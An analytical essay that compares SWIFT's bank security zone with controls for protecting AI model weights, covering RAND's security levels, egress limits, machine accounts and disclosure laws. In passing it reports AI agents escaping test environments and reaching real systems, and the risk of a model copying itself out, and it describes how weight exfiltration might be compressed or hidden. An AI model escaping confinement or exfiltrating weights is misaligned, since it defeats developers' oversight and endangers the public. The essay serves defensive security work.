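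Simulated attacks could come closer to an answer. Goret and de Guzman describe the TIBER scheme, in which supervisors arrange for ethical hackers to attack financial institutions using methods drawn from intelligence about real attackers. If the testers began each exercise with control of the corporate directory and recorded how long they took to reach the payment systems, supervisors could compare banks whose payment systems have a separate directory with banks whose payment systems share the corporate one. Separation may not yet be universal. The same article reports that the National Bank surveyed 132 financial entities in July 2024 about their readiness for new EU rules on digital resilience, and that the main gaps included network segmentation and identity and access management.

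### AI-aided attacks

The past decade's record may be a poor guide to attackers who use AI. *When machines attack* (Yong 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that the most advanced models can find serious vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out multi-step attacks without human direction. Attacks therefore require less skill, time and money. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws and respond to intrusions sooner.

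In 2026 SWIFT is responding with faster and more consistent work on existing controls rather than new ones. According to BDO, it assumes that intruders are already inside and plans to assess new risks, fix weaknesses more quickly and explore AI for defence. BDO's examples of the threat are Anthropic's Mythos model and an incident in which AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into a real company's system.

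Recent attacks on banks give SWIFT's position some support. In October 2026 attackers suspected of using AI got into South Korean banks through the websites of loan agents. According to *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026), the failures that let them in appear to have been the kind of ordinary lapses that US regulators regularly criticise. Familiar rules about suppliers and exposed systems might have closed those routes, but a new rule about AI would not have.

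Haberler's *Dünyanın dört bir yanında banka hesaplarına siber saldırı! Milyonlarca dolar çalındı* (2026) reports attacks that affected 37 financial institutions in South Korea and unauthorised withdrawals from hundreds of customers' accounts in Taiwan, alongside the French theft. Several large incidents in one autumn would be consistent with attacks having become cheaper, but the reports on Taiwan and Arkéa do not establish that the attackers used AI. Withdrawals from customers' accounts also bypass the secure zone.

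SWIFT's position is weakest on speed. CSCF v2022 suggested that banks without a timetable of their own install critical security updates within a month, and the next most serious class within two months. Those periods made sense when a skilled person needed weeks to write an exploit, but they are long if someone can use an AI model to work out from an update, on the day of its release, how to attack banks that have not installed it. The deadline for older direct connections to the back office may be as late as 2028.

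SWIFT also has limited means of knowing whether users now patch faster. Because it does not require a full audit, a bank that patches in three days and one that patches in thirty could both attest that they comply. SWIFT could shorten the suggested patching periods and have assessors check the dates of recent updates, without needing a control specific to AI.

Faster attacks weaken some controls more than others. A firewall with an unpatched flaw may fail on the first day. But if the zone has a separate directory and a second factor, an intruder with no flaw to exploit still has to wait for an operator to log in. An intruder using AI can watch many operators' PCs at once and act within seconds of a login, so a bank would have less time to notice a stolen session, but the intruder still can't steal a session on a weekend when nobody logs in.

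## What the scheme suggests for isolating AI model weights

A bank builds its secure zone to stop intruders from sending messages, whereas an AI developer has to stop them from copying the file that holds a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, explains that this file matters so much because it combines all the computing power, data and research that went into training the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model cheaply, without restrictions or monitoring.

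Weights also suit a zone better than a developer's other secrets do. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), research methods are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can give some of them away. Weights are large files that a developer can keep in a few known places, though developers have not always done so. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

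### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It then defined five security levels, each named for the attackers a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, single sign-on, access logs |
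| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data, enforced by hardware; four independent layers |
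| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND lists single sign-on as a good practice at its lowest security level, and its overview of the higher levels does not mention a separate directory for the systems that hold weights. SWIFT's guidelines treat single sign-on as a danger. These positions are compatible, because a developer could use single sign-on in the office and a different login for the weights. At SL5, the weights would need a separate login system anyway, because a completely isolated network cannot reach the office directory to check a user's identity.

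RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The most detailed update is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. It describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft calls for an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network, with smaller isolated "weight enclaves" inside it for the machines that need the weights. The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028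 or 2029. This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its section on identification covers only chips and does not yet have rules for how people log in.

Others also regard the top level as distant. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach it, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

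There is no record of thefts to test these designs against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone with authorised access does not count as theft.

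### What Anthropic has disclosed

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to protecting model weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough about its controls to compare them with SWIFT's.

In October 2024 Anthropic published plans to replace standing high-privilege access to weights with temporary access, and to give researchers tools that do not touch the weights directly. Part of this was in place by May 2025. Anthropic's report on its "ASL-3" protections, introduced for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, describes a two-party rule. An employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval. The permission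 expires automatically. The company had also divided its network into segments and introduced preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights.

The same report lists single sign-on among the access controls but omits the details that an assessor of a SWIFT zone would ask for first. It does not specify whether people use the office login service to enter the environments that hold weights, whether those environments have their own directory, or which accounts can change the firewalls and the limits on outgoing data. It also does not specify how many people may request access. These omissions do not show that the protections are missing. Anthropic removes some material from its public security roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and a bank would be just as guarded about its zone.

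Full isolation is at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, lists several projects the company considered in February 2026. One was a trial in which everybody, including the staff who train models, would work through a programming interface and never handle raw weights. Anthropic chose two others, a small-scale imitation of a research environment under extreme security and a method of proving which weights produced a given output.

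In May 2026 the company wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, though without the accompanying physical security. It now plans to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". This is faster progress than its doubts in May suggested, but the work is still at the prototype and planning stage.

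Anthropic also limits which attackers it claims to stop. Its ASL-3 security standard covers criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new attack techniques or by recruiting an insider. US prosecutors link the Bangladesh Bank theft to North Korea. The thieves would be hard to place in either category, because they studied one bank at length but sent the same fake job application to others.

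Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry protect more capable models with security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone, because it argues that careful developers would then fall behind and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. SWIFT's members faced a similar problem in 2016 and solved it by making security requirements binding on all members at once.

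### A false payment and a copied model

The comparisons from here on, including the judgments about which of SWIFT's rules could apply to model weights, are inferences from the two sets of documents, not recommendations by SWIFT, RAND or Anthropic.

| | Payment order | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief must do | Get one small message accepted | Move a very large file out |
| How the owner notices | The balance falls | The original is still there |
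| What can be undone | Banks can sometimes stop or recall the money | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Who needs access | A few operators and administrators | Many researchers and engineers, automated jobs and AI agents |
| Who sets the rules | SWIFT, for some 11,800 users | Mostly each developer for itself |
| Strongest attacker in mind | Thieves, some of them backed by states | The most capable states |

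The most important difference between payments and model weights is whether a theft can be undone. After a false payment order has gone out, a recall or a check by the receiving bank can still save the money. Stolen weights pass through no such intermediary, and a developer that discovers the theft a day later can fix the vulnerability, but the thief still has a copy of the model. Protecting weights therefore depends almost entirely on controls that act before and during the copying.

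The theft of weights is also harder to discover than the theft of money because copying weights doesn't change an account balance. The Bangladesh Bank thieves had to conceal the debits, while someone who copies weights has to hide only the records of access and outgoing traffic. Those records need to be stored where the intruder cannot alter them, and RAND's SL4 includes hardware protection of the logs.

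Two differences favour the AI developer. The weights are large, so copying them takes time and produces traffic that somebody could notice. Unlike stolen dollars, a stolen model also loses some value as better models appear.

SWIFT's controls are a minimum that a small bank can be expected to meet. An AI developer that copied them exactly would have a sound base but would still be far from SL4, because SWIFT does not require banks to use special hardware at the boundary, search their own software for hidden flaws or guard against eavesdropping on a computer's electrical emissions.

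### Which of the zone's rules carry over

SWIFT's ban on keeping the zone's login secrets outside it applies to model weights with little change. The office directory, a shared password manager and a researcher's laptop are all bad places to keep a password or key that opens the systems holding weights. The rule is harder for an AI developer to follow, because most of its secrets belong to programs. Software that builds, tests and starts training jobs often holds keys, and people paste these keys into scripts and configuration files. SWIFT's ban on passwords in program code applies to them too.

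The second rule lets the corporate login filter who reaches the boundary but not admit anyone to the zone. This rule would strengthen the kind of two-party approval that Anthropic uses. If the requester and the approver both have accounts in the office directory, an intruder who becomes its administrator and can also register new security keys can register one for each account, request access as the first person and approve it as the second. The two operators at a bank with a shared directory have the same weakness. If the accounts and keys were registered in a separate system, the intruder would have to deceive or rob both people.

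Separate logins for firewall administrators carry over too, but "firewall" has to cover more. The people who can open a developer's zone include those who:

- change the limits on outgoing data
- manage permissions in the cloud provider's console
- run the scheduler, which decides what programs run on which machines
- control the keys that mark a program as approved

Anyone in the last two groups can take weights without touching the firewall, by getting a machine in the zone to run a program that reads them. All four groups need accounts outside the office directory.

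SWIFT's rule on first links protects data moving between the secure zone and the first system outside it. For an AI developer, the most important links are those that bring in code and training data and those that send out the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs in a weight enclave, and to hold outside data in a separate staging area for screening. But if an intruder slips a harmful change into a program before the review and the reviewers miss it, the signature will still be valid, just as a false order made in a bank's own payment software has valid authentication.

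The jump server is only partly useful for isolating model weights. At a bank, it gives the operator a picture of the screen and little else, but a researcher who sees a command line this way can still type a command that copies a file. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ban interactive programming in the enclaves. RAND's SL3 allows authorised people to work with the weights only through software that reduces the risk of copying. A researcher could, for instance, request a measurement of how the model processes a sentence and receive it without being able to read the weights.

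SWIFT lets machines inside the zone communicate freely, which is reasonable for a handful of servers but should not carry over to AI model weights. A training run may use thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, and one compromised machine could request the other machines' shares of the weights. In the SL5 draft, accelerators have to prove their identity to each other before they exchange data, and they encrypt what they send.

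A large secure zone is already costly for a bank, and at an AI developer it could take in most of the computers. Thiergart and colleagues instead keep the enclaves small and use them only for work that needs the weights, such as training the model, running it and studying its internal workings. Other research takes place in the wider isolated network.

How many people need access to the weights depends partly on these interfaces. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND says better interfaces ease the trade-off. If hundreds of researchers can use a model without being able to copy it, the number who can also copy it may be as small as the number of administrators in a bank's secure zone.

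### Machine accounts and AI agents

SWIFT's second login factor applies to people. A training job that starts at 3 a.m. has no phone to check and no token to plug in, so a developer needs another way to decide whether the job is what it appears to be. Consider the steps through which an ordinary job could reach the weights:

1. A researcher, or an AI agent working for one, writes a program. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line.
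2. A second person reviews the program, and the build system signs it.
3. The scheduler assigns it to machines in the zone and gives it a machine account.
4. The program uses that account to open the weights.
5. The results leave the zone.

An intruder who controls the office directory could pose as the researcher in step 1 and the reviewer in step 2. An intruder who steals the machine account's key could skip the first three steps. SWIFT's rules on separate accounts and on involving two people in a payment help against the first attack but do little against the second.

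A developer can guard against key theft by issuing each key for one job and having it expire when the job ends. It can also tie the key to the hardware. Under the SL5 draft, each accelerator has an identity built in during manufacture and can send cryptographic proof of what it is and which basic software it started with. The system that stores the weights could then release them only to a genuine machine running approved software, so a copied key would not work on the thief's own computer. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips do not meet all the requirements and warn that new hardware features take years to develop.

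An incident at Anthropic's suppliers shows both the danger of such keys and the value of a restricted interface. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that programs use. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, although Anthropic closed it the day it found out. The key let the contractors send questions to the models, but nobody took any weights. The breach was serious, but less so than if someone had copied the weights.

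An AI agent inside the boundary can also behave like a dishonest insider. Thiergart and colleagues name this threat, including the possibility that a model tries to copy itself out, but leave specific defences to a later draft. Their existing rule on experiments already helps, because it lets agents write and run experiments quickly, without full human review, only in confined machines outside the enclaves. An agent that needs the model's abilities sends it questions across the boundary, as a customer would.

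Confinement depends on correct setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet through a misconfigured environment at an outside testing company. Applied to AI developers, SWIFT's rule that outsourced work needs the same protection as the bank's own would cover this company. Testing before each run that an agent's environment has no route out would also be sensible.

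A developer should also decide what an agent may approve. If one agent writes a program and another copy of the same model reviews it, the two are no more independent than one bank operator with two passwords. SWIFT's two-person rule suggests that any action that could expose weights needs approval from a person whom the agent cannot impersonate. People cannot review everything thousands of agents do, so this works only if few actions need approval. Anthropic's roadmap relies more on monitoring. The company aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models.

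### How long it takes to copy a trillion weights

A limit on how much data can leave the secure zone could be the most valuable control for protecting model weights, though banks have little use for one.

Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries a billion bits each second, so the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Compare this with thirty-five payment orders, the number the thieves sent from Dhaka, at an assumed 4 kilobytes each:

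| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte of weights | Thirty-five payment orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.001 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 0.01 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1.1 seconds |
| 250 kilobits per second | About a year | 4.5 seconds |

Any bandwidth limit that let a bank keep working would be too loose to delay the payment orders noticeably. For weights, a limit of 10 megabits per second extends a theft from several hours to more than a week. The limit works even if nobody recognises the theft, because an intruder who encrypts the weights or hides them in ordinary-looking answers still has to send every bit through the same narrow connection.

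A developer estimating how long it would take to copy the weights has to use the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports compressing weights more than 16-fold with little loss when the thief can decompress them before running them, and copying time falls in proportion.

Slowing a theft helps only if defenders use the extra time to stop it. The intruders in Dhaka were in the bank's network for about a year, which would have been long enough to take the whole terabyte even at 250 kilobits per second. A limit therefore needs an alarm that goes off when outgoing traffic stays unusually high, and staff who can cut the connection even on a weekend. Anthropic hopes eventually to set its limits so low that an intruder would have great difficulty finishing before being detected. As a side benefit, setting the limits has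 already forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Banks learned something similar when they had to list their back-office connections.

An intruder must also be unable to change the limit. If it is a software setting, anyone who gains administrator access to that software can raise it. RAND and the SL5 draft both call for hardware to enforce it. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. The SL5 draft requires encrypted disks for transfers too large for the network, and forbids anyone to be alone in the rooms where the weights are kept.

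RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed because they pictured different uses. A research group that reads text and charts from a model needs little outgoing capacity. At 250 kilobits per second, about 30,000 characters of plain text can leave the enclave each second, which is more than a large team can read.

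A public service, by contrast, might send 100 million answers a day of 2 kilobytes each. That is 200 gigabytes a day, which adds up to the size of the model every five days. If the limit allowed this much traffic, a thief who used a tenth of it could copy the whole model in 50 days. Spreading the service over ten sites, each with its own copy of the model and a tenth of the limit, helps against a thief who breaks into one site. A thief in all ten could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish as quickly as before.

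Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. To save capacity, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. The limit also burdens training, because machines at different sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Their draft keeps each enclave in a single building, and they concede that training across several sites might become infeasible.

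### Who could play SWIFT's part

SWIFT can demand an attestation because a bank can hardly do without its network. AI developers do not share such a network. The nearest equivalents are their suppliers of computing power and chips, which could write security terms into their contracts. But some of these suppliers build competing models, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to show them its defences.

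Anthropic's policy suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Until governments set this up, standards bodies and auditors could do it by voluntary agreement. Anthropic already has certificates that required audits, such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, but they cover security in general, so a customer cannot learn from them how many people could copy the weights.

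Two sets of rules already require developers to disclose something about weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, binds large developers directly.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
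|---|---|---|
| What a developer shows | A security goal and the measures to meet it, covering at least insiders and attackers not backed by states | How it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office | The public, with sensitive details removed |
| When it must report stolen weights | First report within five days | Within 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury |

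The EU code is closer to SWIFT's scheme than California's law is. It sets an objective, lists measures and accepts alternatives that achieve the same result, and an authority receives more detail than the public does. California's law relies more on public disclosure. The state can fine a developer that does not follow its own published practices, but the law does not require an independent audit of them.

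California's law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied a model and used it quietly for years, the developer might never have to report the theft as such an incident. A policy proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June would close this gap by counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, whether or not it had yet caused harm. SWIFT's late discovery of the Banco del Austro theft supports this broader reporting duty, since an earlier warning might have helped Bangladesh Bank.

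New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and has its own cybersecurity rules for them. The department probably has more experience with schemes like SWIFT's than any other existing authority.

Like SWIFT's controls, these rules grew partly out of what the industry had written for itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. That makes the rules practical, but it also brings in the frameworks' vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy of the time a score of 10% for measurable containment thresholds, because the company had offered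 only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to containment. An assessor cannot easily test whether a company is "highly protected". A useful attestation would need statements that an outsider could check:

- which systems hold weights, and how the developer searches for stray copies
- whether an administrator of the office directory could open the weights without anybody else's help
- how much data can leave each environment per day, and who can change the limit
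- when an outside team last tried to copy out a dummy file as large as the model, and how far it got

Developers worry that such answers would guide attackers. A developer could publish only the result and give the four answers to a regulator, much as SWIFT shares more with supervisors than with business partners.

SWIFT could hardly inspect all its users, but perhaps only a dozen or two developers train frontier models, so a government could inspect all of them every year. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the US standards agency NIST has announced a task force to test leading models before release. Capability tests do not show who could copy a model, but the same visits could include an inspection of the secure zone.

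Inspection by another country would be harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining a model's weights to a few data centres so that another party could confirm that they are secure, even against insiders. That party might be a rival state, which would also learn how the defences work.

SWIFT relies heavily on pressure from business partners, but this pressure would be weaker for AI developers. A bank that accepts a false order from a careless partner may be liable for the money, so it has a reason to read the partner's attestation. A company that pays to use a model loses little if somebody steals the weights, and the theft may harm people who never dealt with the developer. Publishing attestations would therefore be less effective than it is among banks, and security would depend more on a regulator that reads them and can require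 fixes.
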